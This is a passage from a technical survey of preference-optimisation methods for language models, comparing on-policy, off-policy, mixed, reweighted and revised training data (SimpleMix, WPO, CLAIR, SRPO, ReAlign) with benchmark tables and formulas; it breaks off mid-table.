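The hypothesis therefore predicts which data will work better, but a cruder rule does equally well. Recommending on-policy data whenever the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate is above a threshold gets all 15 DPO cases right, for any threshold between 13.7% and 20.8%. That range was chosen after seeing the results, so the rule's success doesn't show that the test is useless. It does suggest that the results show little more than that weak models did better with the dataset and strong ones with their own answers.

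A policy's stage also depends on the dataset and the judge, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the same policy can be in both stages at once if these differ. A one-billion-parameter policy compared with GPT-4's answers would almost always be in the first stage. The test would favour GPT-4's answers however low a probability the policy assigned them, because it measures only which answers the judge prefers and not whether training on them is likely to be stable.

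### Maths and coding against creative writing

Li and Khashabi asked whether the better data source depends on the task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, once with the dataset's response pairs and once with pairs sampled from the model, and used the same 27B reward model to label both. They then used GPT-4o mini to sort the AlpacaEval 2 prompts into 16 categories and compared the two sources on four of them.

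| Category | On-policy minus off-policy, points of win rate |
|---|---|
| Coding | +7.02 |
| Maths | +5.72 |
| Creative writing | −2.85 |
| Personal recommendations | −3.29 |

They had expected on-policy data to help with tasks with a right answer and to make little difference elsewhere. They based the first expectation on the results of Ivison and colleagues, in which PPO gained most on school maths problems. The advantage didn't grow with answer length, so length probably doesn't explain it.

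The differences for open-ended tasks are too small to be strong evidence. If the 16 categories were equally large, each would have about 50 prompts, and a win rate near 28% would have a standard error of about six points. Comparing two models on the same prompts reduces the noise somewhat, but probably not enough to make a three-point difference reliable. The maths and coding results are also based on a judge's preference between two answers, since nobody checked the solutions or ran the code, but they are consistent with the earlier maths experiments by Yan and colleagues, where fully on-policy pairs gave the best scores.

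Across all prompts, off-policy and on-policy data performed almost equally well. Off-policy data was 0.6 points better for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on-policy data was 0.9 points better for Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Both models are fairly strong compared with the answers in UltraFeedback, so the result may not hold for a one-billion-parameter policy.

### Mixing the two sources

If the two kinds of data have different strengths, combining them might give both. Li and Khashabi's SimpleMix takes half of the training pairs from the dataset and half from the SFT model, keeps the total number the same and trains with ordinary DPO. They compared it with two more complicated methods.

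HyPO, by Song and colleagues, trains with DPO on the dataset's preference pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from answers the policy generates during training. These answers need no labels because HyPO uses them only to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The penalty restores some of the protection against drift that DPO lacks compared with RLHF. (Yuan and colleagues' method for correcting the reference margin is also called HyPO but is unrelated.)

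DPO-Mix-P, by Shi and colleagues, uses no foreign answers at all. It samples from two blends of the current policy and the SFT model:

$$\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}^{-1/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}^{1/2}$$

Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and training has raised the first one's probability from 10% to 40%. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, the first blend gives this token 62% and the second gives it 21%. One answer therefore goes further in the direction of training than the policy has, and the other goes part of the way back. The two answers differ more than two ordinary samples would, but neither can contain anything to which both models give almost no probability.

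The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. The answers in HelpSteer2 come from people and several Nvidia and Mistral models. Every method used the same number of pairs.

| Method | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Tülu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
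| Off-policy DPO | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
| On-policy DPO | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| HyPO | 18.11 | 18.19 | 27.91 | 27.15 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.25 | 17.75 | 27.79 | 27.11 |
| SimpleMix | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

SimpleMix came first in every column. The paper's summary gives its average lead as 6.03 points over DPO with a single data source and 3.05 over the two complicated methods, HyPO and DPO-Mix-P, but these figures match only the Tülu results. For Llama, the average leads are 3.00 and 1.78, and HyPO and DPO-Mix-P were no better than plain off-policy DPO on UltraFeedback.

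SimpleMix also had the highest average over eight other benchmarks for each model and dataset, by 0.4 to 1.0 points. Part of its lead with Tülu on UltraFeedback comes from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Training on either source alone lowered Tülu's MMLU score by about five points from 63.67, while training on the mixture only lowered it to 63.60. Neither source caused such a drop with HelpSteer2, so mixing may have prevented a problem specific to UltraFeedback.

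Mixing makes the data more varied, and Li and Khashabi tested whether variety alone could explain the gain. They raised the sampling temperature for Llama's own answers, or prompted the model to make each new answer different from the previous ones.

| Data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average reward | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, temperature 1 | −9.44 | 26.94 |
| Own answers, temperature 2 | −10.56 | 26.77 |
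| Own answers, temperature 3 | −10.77 | 26.18 |
| Own answers, told to differ | −10.75 | 21.41 |
| SimpleMix | −3.39 | 29.41 |

The more varied data was lower in quality and didn't help. This is a problem for the two-stage hypothesis if "diversity" means variety of any kind, although Llama would be in the stage where diversity matters less. SimpleMix's data had a much higher average reward, so the gain from mixing may be partly due to better data quality.

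Li and Khashabi's filtering experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained on the top 10% to 50% of UltraFeedback pairs, ranked by one property at a time: total reward, total log-probability under the SFT model, the reward gap, or dissimilarity of the two answers. Ranking by total reward worked best at every size except 50%. When they mixed the top 40% by reward with an equal number of on-policy pairs, the result was better than with unfiltered off-policy data. For both models, a half-and-half mixture beat the other ratios they tried.

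Half the pairs in the mix are still off-policy. Their answers are as improbable under the policy as they were before mixing, and the rejected ones can still cause squeezing. This did no visible harm to two fairly strong 8B models, but the same answers would be less probable under a much weaker policy, and that policy's own answers, which make up the other half of the mix, would be worse.

### Fine-tuning on the answers first

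SFT warm-up moves the policy towards the data before DPO starts. In the running example, if warm-up raises a foreign chosen answer's average log-probability from −2.0 per token to −1.2, the probability of a typical token rises from 14% to 30%. The rejected answers often become more likely too, because they share much of the chosen answers' style and content, so DPO then penalises text that is less improbable under the policy.

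Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, tested this under a severe mismatch. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, on a preference dataset that another team had collected for a different family of models. Plain DPO converged slowly, which they attribute to unstable gradients. When they added an SFT term to DPO's loss, the loss fell quickly, then slowly, then quickly again. Training was steadiest with SFT followed by DPO, which also gave the lowest final loss and the highest share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

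This comparison supports the claim that warm-up makes training smoother, but it has no benchmark scores, so it doesn't show that warm-up makes the model better. The policy has already trained on the chosen answers during warm-up, so the pairs may simply be easier for it to separate. In Mouiche and Bahi's results, a large gain in margin came with serious damage to other answers.

On-policy data can make even a strong model worse if the labels are crude. Yu and colleagues used on-policy pairs in their main experiments. When they selected pairs by whether the final answer was correct, the model's average on three benchmarks fell from 81.14 to 75.82. The average rose to 82.69 when a judge instead scored each answer against a checklist written for that question.

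Warm-up seems to matter most for weak policies. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) reused answers that a teacher model had written during its own reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems. The teacher had attempted each problem 16 times, with each attempt recorded as right or wrong. DPO on pairs of right and wrong attempts worked well for many students but collapsed on weaker ones, those that gave the chosen answers the lowest probability. This is possibly because, when both answers are very improbable, the first updates can change their log-probabilities so much that the pair loses nearly all its weight before the student has properly learned to tell them apart.

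The remedy divides the problems by difficulty. SFT first trains the student on the teacher's answers to problems that the teacher always solved. DPO then uses the problems that the teacher solved only some of the time, from the easiest to the hardest. The SFT warm-up therefore trains on different answers from the chosen ones in DPO, though the same teacher wrote both, so it has to make the teacher's way of writing more likely in general.

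For each problem, Tiwari and colleagues keep the right and wrong answers to which the teacher assigned the highest probability, because students tend to assign high probability to the same answers. This agreement was strongest for students from the Qwen3 family and weakest for Gemma-2-2B. On average, students trained on these answers did about as well as students trained the usual way, on correct new solutions from the fully trained teacher.

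Warm-up can also make a model worse. In the experiments by Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, SFT on translated instruction data lowered the 3B model's average test scores by 1.4 to 11.3 points, depending on the language and the data mixture. Even SFT on the model's own highest-scoring answers lowered them by 3.0 to 10.6 points. The learning rate for SFT was 40 times the rate for DPO, so a lower learning rate might do less harm. But a small policy can lose abilities during SFT, and DPO afterwards won't necessarily restore them.

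### Giving foreign pairs less weight

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, leave both the policy and the data as they are and change how much each pair counts. Imagine that the policy keeps writing pairs of answers at random, and that one keeps a pair only if it happens to be in the preference dataset. After enough attempts, each pair in the dataset would turn up in proportion to the product of its two answers' probabilities. WPO (weighted preference optimisation) skips the sampling and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that plays the same role:

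$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}}=w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}},\qquad w(x,y)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big)$$

$w$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, because the probability of the whole answer would be far too small to use. Training treats the weights as constants when computing each update, so the policy can't reduce its loss just by making a pair improbable.

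With the running figures of −0.6 per token for the policy's own answers and −2.0 for foreign ones, the weights are as follows.

| Pair | Weight of chosen answer | Weight of rejected answer | Weight of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the policy | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Foreign chosen, policy's rejected | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Both foreign | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The policy's own pair is weighted about 16 times as heavily as the foreign one. The weights also change during training. If DPO pushes a rejected answer from −0.6 down to −2.0, the pair's weight falls to a quarter of what it was. This protects against squeezing in much the same way as Mouiche and Bahi's gate.

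This simple version gives even the policy's own answers low weights wherever many next tokens are plausible. To correct this, the final method divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy, $\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)^2$. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this average is 0.54 and their weights are 1.30, 0.37 and 0.19. Over tokens sampled from the policy, the weights average exactly 1. On a Mistral 7B model, this adjustment raised WPO's win rate from 22.0 to 24.4, compared with 20.6 for DPO.

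Zhou and colleagues also built a hybrid dataset. For each prompt, they took five answers from the policy and one from GPT-4 Turbo, had GPT-4 Turbo score them all, and paired a high-scoring answer with a worse one. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five training runs.

| Data | Loss | Mistral 7B after SFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 9.5 | 26.0 |
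| UltraFeedback | DPO | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| UltraFeedback | WPO | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| Hybrid | DPO | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| Hybrid | WPO | 42.0 | 45.8 |

Reweighting added 1.6 to 5.6 points, while the hybrid data added 16 to 17 with plain DPO. The second comparison is biased towards the hybrid data, because GPT-4 Turbo supplied some of the answers, scored them all, and is the benchmark's judge and baseline. Reweighting raised SimPO's win rate on the Mistral model only from 21.5 to 21.9.

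With the WPO loss, off-policy data worked slightly better than on-policy data for Mistral but worse for Llama. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of Mistral's own samples. The Mistral model is much like Zephyr, so this repeats the first-round pattern that Sun and colleagues found with a different loss.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO did not completely close the gap between off-policy and on-policy training. A more basic drawback for a weak policy is that WPO gives the least weight to answers containing something the policy would hardly ever write, which are the most useful answers a stronger model can provide. Li and Khashabi's filtering results suggest that this weighting can do more harm than good, since selecting pairs by quality worked better than selecting those likely under the policy.

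Weighting pairs only by the rejected answer's probability avoids part of the problem. In the example, it gives a pair with a foreign chosen answer and the policy's own rejected answer a weight of 0.55, the same as a pair written entirely by the policy. When Zhou and colleagues tested this variant, it did about as well as the full method. Weighting only by the chosen answer's probability did worse than the full method and usually worse than plain DPO. These results suggest that it matters more for the rejected answer to be on-policy, and that the chosen answer can come from a stronger model with less harm. But the two mixed combinations did badly in the maths experiments by Yan and colleagues, so a foreign chosen answer may still have to resemble the policy's own answer in everything except quality.

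## Preference pairs made by revising the model's own answers

A stronger model can produce the chosen answer by editing the policy's own answer. The edited version keeps much of the policy's wording, so the two answers in a pair should differ mainly in quality. The training prompt stays the same and does not include the policy's original answer, or draft. A model can also be trained to improve drafts, with both the prompt and a draft in its input. ReAlign combines the two approaches. Including the draft in the input usually makes an edited answer more probable.

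### Editing answers with few changes

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested revision as a source of preference data with a method called CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). The policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote each answer, with instructions to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy every part that needed no correction. The rewrite became the chosen answer and Llama's original became the rejected one. In one example, Llama counted two Paris restaurants in a table that listed three. The rewrite corrected the number and kept the outline, but it also reworded several sentences.

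They built three other datasets from the same prompts for comparison. In the table, overlap is the share of all tokens in the two answers that occur in both, and edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other.

| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's edit of Llama's answer | Llama | 43.1% | 1,108 |
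| On-policy judge | Llama | Llama | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama | 24.4% | 1,607 |
| Off-policy judge | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 1,203 |

The two answers in a CLAIR pair were the most alike, but only slightly more alike than two of Llama's own samples. Their edit distance was more than a thousand characters, so many of the "minimal" revisions were probably fairly extensive.

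The main test was MixEval-Hard, which combines 988 questions with known answers from existing benchmarks. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained for 18 passes over each dataset and tested the model after every pass. The next table shows the change in points from Llama's starting score, which was 41.45% on the June 2024 version of the benchmark. APO-zero is a loss they introduced alongside CLAIR.

| Dataset | DPO, best pass | DPO, mean | APO-zero, best pass | APO-zero, mean | DPO, best pass, August version |
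|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | −1.68 | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.05 |
| On-policy judge | +4.00 | +0.56 | +4.65 | +0.02 | +5.20 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 | −6.94 | −1.70 | −2.72 | −3.10 |
| Off-policy judge | +1.10 | −0.74 | +0.80 | −1.99 | +4.30 |

In both CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen answer and Llama every rejected one, but only in CLAIR did GPT-4 Turbo edit Llama's answers instead of writing fresh ones. DPO on the edited answers led to scores 5.55 points higher in June and 8.15 higher in August than DPO on the fresh ones. This is good evidence that editing makes a stronger model's answers safer to use in preference pairs. SFT on the fresh answers raised the June score by up to 2.45 points, so the answers themselves were not bad. The harm came from contrasting them with Llama's answers, from which they differed in many irrelevant ways.

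CLAIR's large gain depended on APO-zero. Under DPO, it scored 3.45 points below Llama's own pairs in June and about the same in August.

### Why the loss mattered

DPO's loss leaves open whether the chosen answer becomes more or less likely. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) specifies the direction. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, its two versions are

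$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

APO-zero favours raising the chosen answer's probability and lowering the rejected answer's, while APO-down favours lowering both, with a larger drop for the rejected answer. The example below compares two outcomes with the same reward difference.

| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
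|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0.13 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.13 | −0.22 | −0.61 |

DPO trains only the gap between the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can widen that gap while raising both or lowering both. The better loss depends on whether the chosen answers are better than what the policy already writes. In CLAIR, the chosen answers are GPT-4 Turbo's edits of the model's own answers. They were usually better, so training should make them more likely. Most of UltraFeedback's chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and on those pairs APO-down, which lowers the likelihood of both answers, had the best June result, a gain of 2.70 points. On CLAIR, APO-down never improved the June score and lowered it by 5.22 points on average.

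On held-out CLAIR pairs, DPO at first raised the rewards, much as APO-zero did, but they then drifted towards the low values typical of APO-down. This looks like the likelihood displacement that other studies attribute to similarity between the two answers, which revision increases. Even after successful training, Llama assigned higher probability to the rejected CLAIR answers than to the edits, because it had written the rejected answers and they were much more probable to begin with.

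In the August version, the choice of loss appears less important. APO-zero's best gain on CLAIR was 5.95 points, only 0.90 above DPO's, although its mean gain was still 1.62 points higher. The best-pass figures are also optimistic for every method, because the same benchmark was used to choose the pass and to score it. With 988 questions, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the highest of 18 such scores will tend to be inflated by chance.

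CLAIR's gain was also uneven. About four of the 7.65 points came from the factual questions in TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%, while accuracy on the MMLU questions fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, training on Llama's own pairs with APO-zero gained 5.51 points, slightly more than CLAIR's 5.08, and training on them with APO-down gained 7.63. The evidence that editing works better than using a stronger model's unedited answers is therefore much clearer than the evidence that it works better than using on-policy data.

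### Bridging the two answers of an existing pair

Unlike CLAIR, which needs new answers from the policy, *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from existing preference pairs. GPT-4 edits the rejected answer, using the chosen one as a guide, and the edited version replaces the chosen answer. This "bridging" makes the two answers more alike, but it brings them closer to what the policy would write only if the policy wrote the rejected answer.

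In the experiments on maths and question answering, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B wrote the rejected answers. Bridging raised DPO's average accuracy from 61.3% to 63.4% on question answering and from 48.3% to 49.1% on maths. In the instruction-following experiments, where both answers came from UltraFeedback, bridging raised a Llama 3 8B model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.0% to 20.6%, so more similar answers seem to help even when both are off-policy. But the raw win rate fell slightly, from 14.8% to 14.4%, and the Arena-Hard score fell from 17.6% to 16.8%. The model's answers had become about a quarter shorter, and the gain on AlpacaEval 2 appears only after correcting for length.

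Jiang and colleagues also measured gradients. They sorted the UltraFeedback pairs into six groups by how much the two answers differed, and trained a separate model on each group before and after bridging. The table shows the four groups with the most similar answers. Edit distance here is a fraction, with higher values for less similar answers.

| Edit distance | Gradient norm | Win rate | Edit distance, bridged | Gradient norm, bridged | Win rate, bridged |
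|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 3.31 | 7.68 | 0.45 | 3.47 | 10.82 |
| 0.70 | 4.85 | 9.49 | 0.52 | 4.80 | 10.87 |
| 0.73 | 4.86 | 10.50 | 0.56 | 5.20 | 12.54 |
| 0.76 | 5.33 | 10.01 | 0.61 | 5.39 | 14.34 |

Among the original pairs, gradients grew with edit distance and reached 13.00 in the most dissimilar group. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that dissimilar pairs make DPO more erratic. But bridging reduced the edit distance in these four groups without making the gradients smaller, so smaller gradients do not explain the higher win rates there. Another property of the pairs, such as length, may explain why gradients grew with edit distance.

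Their full method also gives extra weight to the tokens that differ between the two answers. Each differing token counts $1+\min(1/p,\delta)$ times, where $p$ is the probability the policy gives it. With $\delta=3$, which worked best, a token of probability 0.9 counts about twice and one of probability 0.1 counts four times. This is the opposite of WPO, which gives less weight to answers that are improbable under the policy, but it fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that the less likely tokens carry most of the useful signal. The weighting raised the Llama model's win rate from 20.6% to 22.4%. With SimPO, bridging and weighting together raised it only from 21.3% to 21.9%.

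Llama 3 70B can replace GPT-4 as the editor, and with it the full method's win rate was 21.8%. The win rate dropped to 19.8% when the editor didn't have the chosen answer as a guide. It was 18.9% when the editor made the chosen answer worse instead of making the rejected one better, perhaps because language models are bad at imitating natural mistakes.

### Learning to improve a draft

When revision is the task, the draft becomes part of the input. Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, train one model both to answer a prompt and to improve an answer that it is shown. Their objective, SRPO for short, treats the two roles as opponents in a game. With $\pi$ for the policy that answers directly and $\pi_\dagger$ for the one that revises, it is

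$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi_\dagger}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_\dagger}\Big[P(y'\succ y\mid x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\dagger\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

The revising policy maximises the chance that a judge prefers its version $y'$ to the draft $y$. The direct policy minimises that chance, so it should write answers that even the best possible reviser could improve only a little. The two KL terms keep both policies close to the reference model.

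As with DPO, the exact solution leads to a loss on fixed preference pairs, with no need to play the game out. Let $g(y\mid\cdot)$ be the gain in an answer's log-probability over the reference model for a given input. The first part of the loss trains revision:

$$\Big(\tfrac12-\beta\big[g(y_w\mid y_l,x)-g(y_l\mid y_l,x)\big]\Big)^2+\Big(\tfrac12-\beta\big[g(y_w\mid y_w,x)-g(y_l\mid y_w,x)\big]\Big)^2$$

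Training uses each pair twice, once with the rejected answer as the draft, which the model learns to replace with the chosen answer, and once with the chosen answer as the draft, which it learns to keep. In both cases, the target is for the chosen answer's gain to exceed the rejected answer's by $1/(2\beta)$. Unlike DPO's loss, this loss rises again once the difference exceeds the target.

The second part links revision to direct answering:

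$$\Big(1-\beta\big[g(y_w\mid y_l,x)+g(y_w\mid x)-g(y_l\mid y_w,x)-g(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big)^2$$

A parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the revision part. The drafts come from the dataset during training, but at test time the model revises its own drafts. If other models wrote the dataset's answers, the model learns to correct mistakes that may differ from its own.

Choi and colleagues argue that SRPO's ideal solution, unlike DPO's, doesn't depend on where the answers in the data came from. In their example with three possible answers, C beats A 70% of the time and B 75% of the time, and A beats B 99% of the time. If all three are equally common in the data, C has the highest average win rate, 65% against A's 60% (counting a comparison with an identical answer as half a win). If B makes up 70% of the data, A's average rises to 81% and C's only to 71%. DPO then favours A, although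 C beats A head to head. SRPO still favours C. The example relies on preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model, under which C would beat B more than 99% of the time. When that model holds and there are enough data, DPO's ideal solution doesn't depend on the source either.

To test whether revising at test time helps, Choi and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with SRPO and with DPO on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries of news articles with human-written ones. Without revision, SRPO's win rate was 10.5 points higher than DPO's. After five rounds of revision, SRPO's win rate reached about 90% and its lead grew to 15.2 points, so more than two thirds of the final lead was present before any revision. The DPO model, which had not been trained to revise, gained nothing from revising its summaries.

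Results on broader instructions were more mixed. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback and tested on Arena-Hard prompts, SRPO's direct answers won 53.7% of comparisons with DPO's and 63.1% with SimPO's. When both models revised their answers once, SRPO won 67.5% and 74.9%, but it had an advantage because it was the only model trained to revise. After one revision, SRPO beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 56% of comparisons, but further revisions made its answers worse.

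In the summarisation tests, the revision part of the loss alone did almost as well as the best combination, while the second part alone did worse. The revision part has no term for direct answers. Because the same network revises and answers directly, training it to revise can still change its direct answers, but the change could be small.

### Rewriting answers for supervised fine-tuning

SFT has a similar problem with answers the model didn't write, and researchers have tried rewriting those too. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had the model sample ten solutions to each of 48,000 maths problems and kept a correct one if there was any. If all ten were wrong, they gave the model the reference solution and had it try again in its own words. If that also failed, they kept the reference solution in the data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about 60% of the problems unaided and another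 24% with the reference solution.

SFT on the original solutions lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over five maths tests from 15.41% to 11.39%, while SFT on the rewritten solutions raised it to 19.14%. Qwen's average rose from 21.67% to 23.23% with the original solutions and to 30.33% with the rewritten ones. But for the problems that Qwen solved only with help, rewriting made the solutions just slightly more likely under the model, raising their average log-probability from −281 to −259. For the problems that Qwen solved itself, the average rose from −184 to −83.

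Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, attribute this to the change of input. When a model rewrites a reference solution, its output is likely given the problem, the solution and the instruction to rewrite. SFT then trains the model to produce that text given only the problem, and the text may be much less likely under that input. The same objection applies to any edited answer used in an ordinary preference pair.

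They address this by training a separate rewriter with reinforcement learning. A rewrite gets a reward only if its answer and reasoning pass a check. The reward is larger if the rewrite has a high probability under the original model given the problem alone, and if it differs in meaning from the other rewrites of the same solution. They tested two models of the size ReAlign is meant for. The table gives average accuracy on maths and on general benchmarks.

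| Training | Llama 3.2 1B, maths | 1B, general | Llama 3.2 3B, maths | 3B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.42 | 27.34 | 18.90 | 45.21 |
| SFT, original solutions | 15.40 | 22.60 | 21.81 | 37.26 |
| SFT, rewrites by the method in *Mind the Gap* | 12.92 | 24.41 | 20.30 | 40.44 |
| GRPO on the model's own answers | 12.88 | 25.85 | 19.83 | 43.18 |
| SFT, trained rewriter | 15.10 | 25.92 | 21.12 | 43.17 |

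Training on the original solutions improved maths the most but also did the most damage to other abilities. Training on the models' own answers did much less damage but improved maths only a little. The trained rewriter's solutions kept most of the maths gain and did about as little damage as GRPO. Without the reward for probability, the 3B model's general score fell from 43.17 to 39.37, which suggests that staying close to the model's own distribution protected its general abilities.

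The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rewriter was trained on 50,000 extra problems. Training the rewriter for the 3B model took 38 GPU-hours, while the SFT itself took about six. Small models are also unreliable rewriters. With the method from Zhao and colleagues, only 53% of the 1B model's rewrites passed the check, and training the rewriter raised this to 60%. A stronger model's rewrites would pass more often, but they would probably be further from the small model's usual output.

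### Learning from corrections without seeing them

A model that has learned to revise doesn't necessarily give better first answers. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had a model answer, receive written criticism and answer again. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns improved the second answer but barely changed the first. They therefore used the second answers as training data for the original prompt, without the first attempt or the criticism in the input. This method beat GRPO on puzzles, competition maths and creative writing.

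The model writes each second answer with a criticism in its input, so in principle the answer should be weighted by its probability without the criticism divided by its probability with it. If every token is 2% less likely without the criticism, a 200-token answer gets a weight of $0.98^{200}$, or about 0.018. Small differences per token therefore make the weights vary enormously. Song and colleagues got more stable training and better results by leaving the weights out, though this introduced some bias.

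GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and this also had to change. If criticism makes 95% of second answers correct, all eight in a group are correct 66% of the time. Their rewards then all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from them. Comparing their rewards with the average reward of the first answers avoids this.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, leave out the second answer altogether. Their method, SDPO, shows the model some feedback $f$, such as an error message from a failed program, and uses it to recompute the probabilities of the tokens in the first attempt. The model without the feedback then learns to match these probabilities:

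$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\Big)$$

During each update, the token probabilities computed with the feedback stay fixed. If a token had a probability of 0.5 without the feedback and 0.05 with it, training makes the token less likely. Positions where the feedback leaves the probabilities unchanged contribute nothing to the update. The attempts are strictly on-policy, and the new information comes from the feedback instead of a stronger model's answer.

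SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on programming problems to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The advantage grew with model size because the method relies on the model's ability to understand feedback. This reliance is a drawback for policies of one to three billion parameters, which need the most help.

The kind of feedback also matters. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared a step-by-step critique of the model's own solution with a complete reference solution. The critique gave an average score 5.27 points higher than the reference solution. It changed probabilities mainly where the reasoning had failed, whereas the reference solution also changed them at correct steps, because it took a different route to the answer. CLAIR's advantage over unedited GPT-4 Turbo answers probably has a similar cause.

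The model can write the feedback itself if it has something to check its attempt against. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), the student compared each attempt with a reference answer and wrote one or two points of advice. At the best learning rates, training on this advice matched the best SFT run on the new task without loss of earlier abilities. SD-Zero, which the survey *A Brief Overview* (2026) describes, needs even less outside information. The same model writes and revises the answer, and the only outside information it receives is whether its first attempt was right.

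## How ReAlign turns revision into a training task

ReAlign trains the policy on two kinds of preference pair. One kind is made from its own answers, as in ordinary on-policy training. For the other, the policy sees a draft it wrote and learns to prefer a better revision over a worse one, with both revisions written by a separate reviser. Chen and colleagues justify the revision pairs with an argument in four steps:

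1. A weak policy learns more from strong answers than from its own.
2. Strong answers lie too far from what the policy would write and can destabilise its training.
3. Conditioning on the policy's draft brings strong answers closer to the policy.
4. Pairs of revisions can therefore be informative and learnable at the same time.

The experiments with small models support the first step fairly well. The second holds at least for pairs that combine answers from very different sources. The third covers two effects. First, the reviser reads a draft before it writes, so its answer may keep some of the policy's wording. Second, the policy also has a draft in its input during training, which may make the answer more probable than the prompt alone would. Chen and colleagues write that conditioning on a draft ensures more overlap with the policy's distribution, but this depends on whether the reviser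 has learned to use the draft.

### Training the reviser

The training data start from UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts. Gemma 2 27B, Mistral Large, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each generate five new answers to every prompt. A reward model, ArmoRM, ranks the 20 answers to each prompt from best (rank 1) to worst (rank 20). The reviser starts as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is larger than any of the policies it helps to train. Chen and colleagues also tried a three-billion-parameter reviser.

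Training begins with SFT on 30% of the prompts. The input is the prompt and a draft, which is the answer at rank 20, and the target is the answer at rank 1. Choi and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn to write good answers from the prompt alone and ignore the draft. The risk seems real here because the draft and the target are independent samples. Even if the four models were equally good, the two answers would come from different models 79% of the time, so copying from the draft would rarely help much.

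In *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that an earlier reviser, trained with SFT to turn low-ranked answers into high-ranked ones, changed every answer it was given and sometimes made good ones worse. They then taught it to label each draft as needing a major revision, a minor one or none. ReAlign replaces the labels with a round of DPO, in which the reviser learns to make a draft slightly better instead of slightly worse. This round uses the ordinary DPO loss, with the draft added to the input.

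The paper's main text and appendix differ on how to choose the better and worse answers for each draft. Both divide the ranking into four quantiles, which puts the drafts at ranks 5, 10 and 15. The main text uses the draft's immediate neighbours in the ranking, while the appendix's algorithm takes the answers from the neighbouring quantile boundaries. The gaps below are the expected differences in reward, in standard deviations, if the 20 rewards follow a normal distribution.

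| Draft | Main text | Gap | Appendix | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 5 | 4 over 6 | 0.33 | 5 over 10 | 0.68 |
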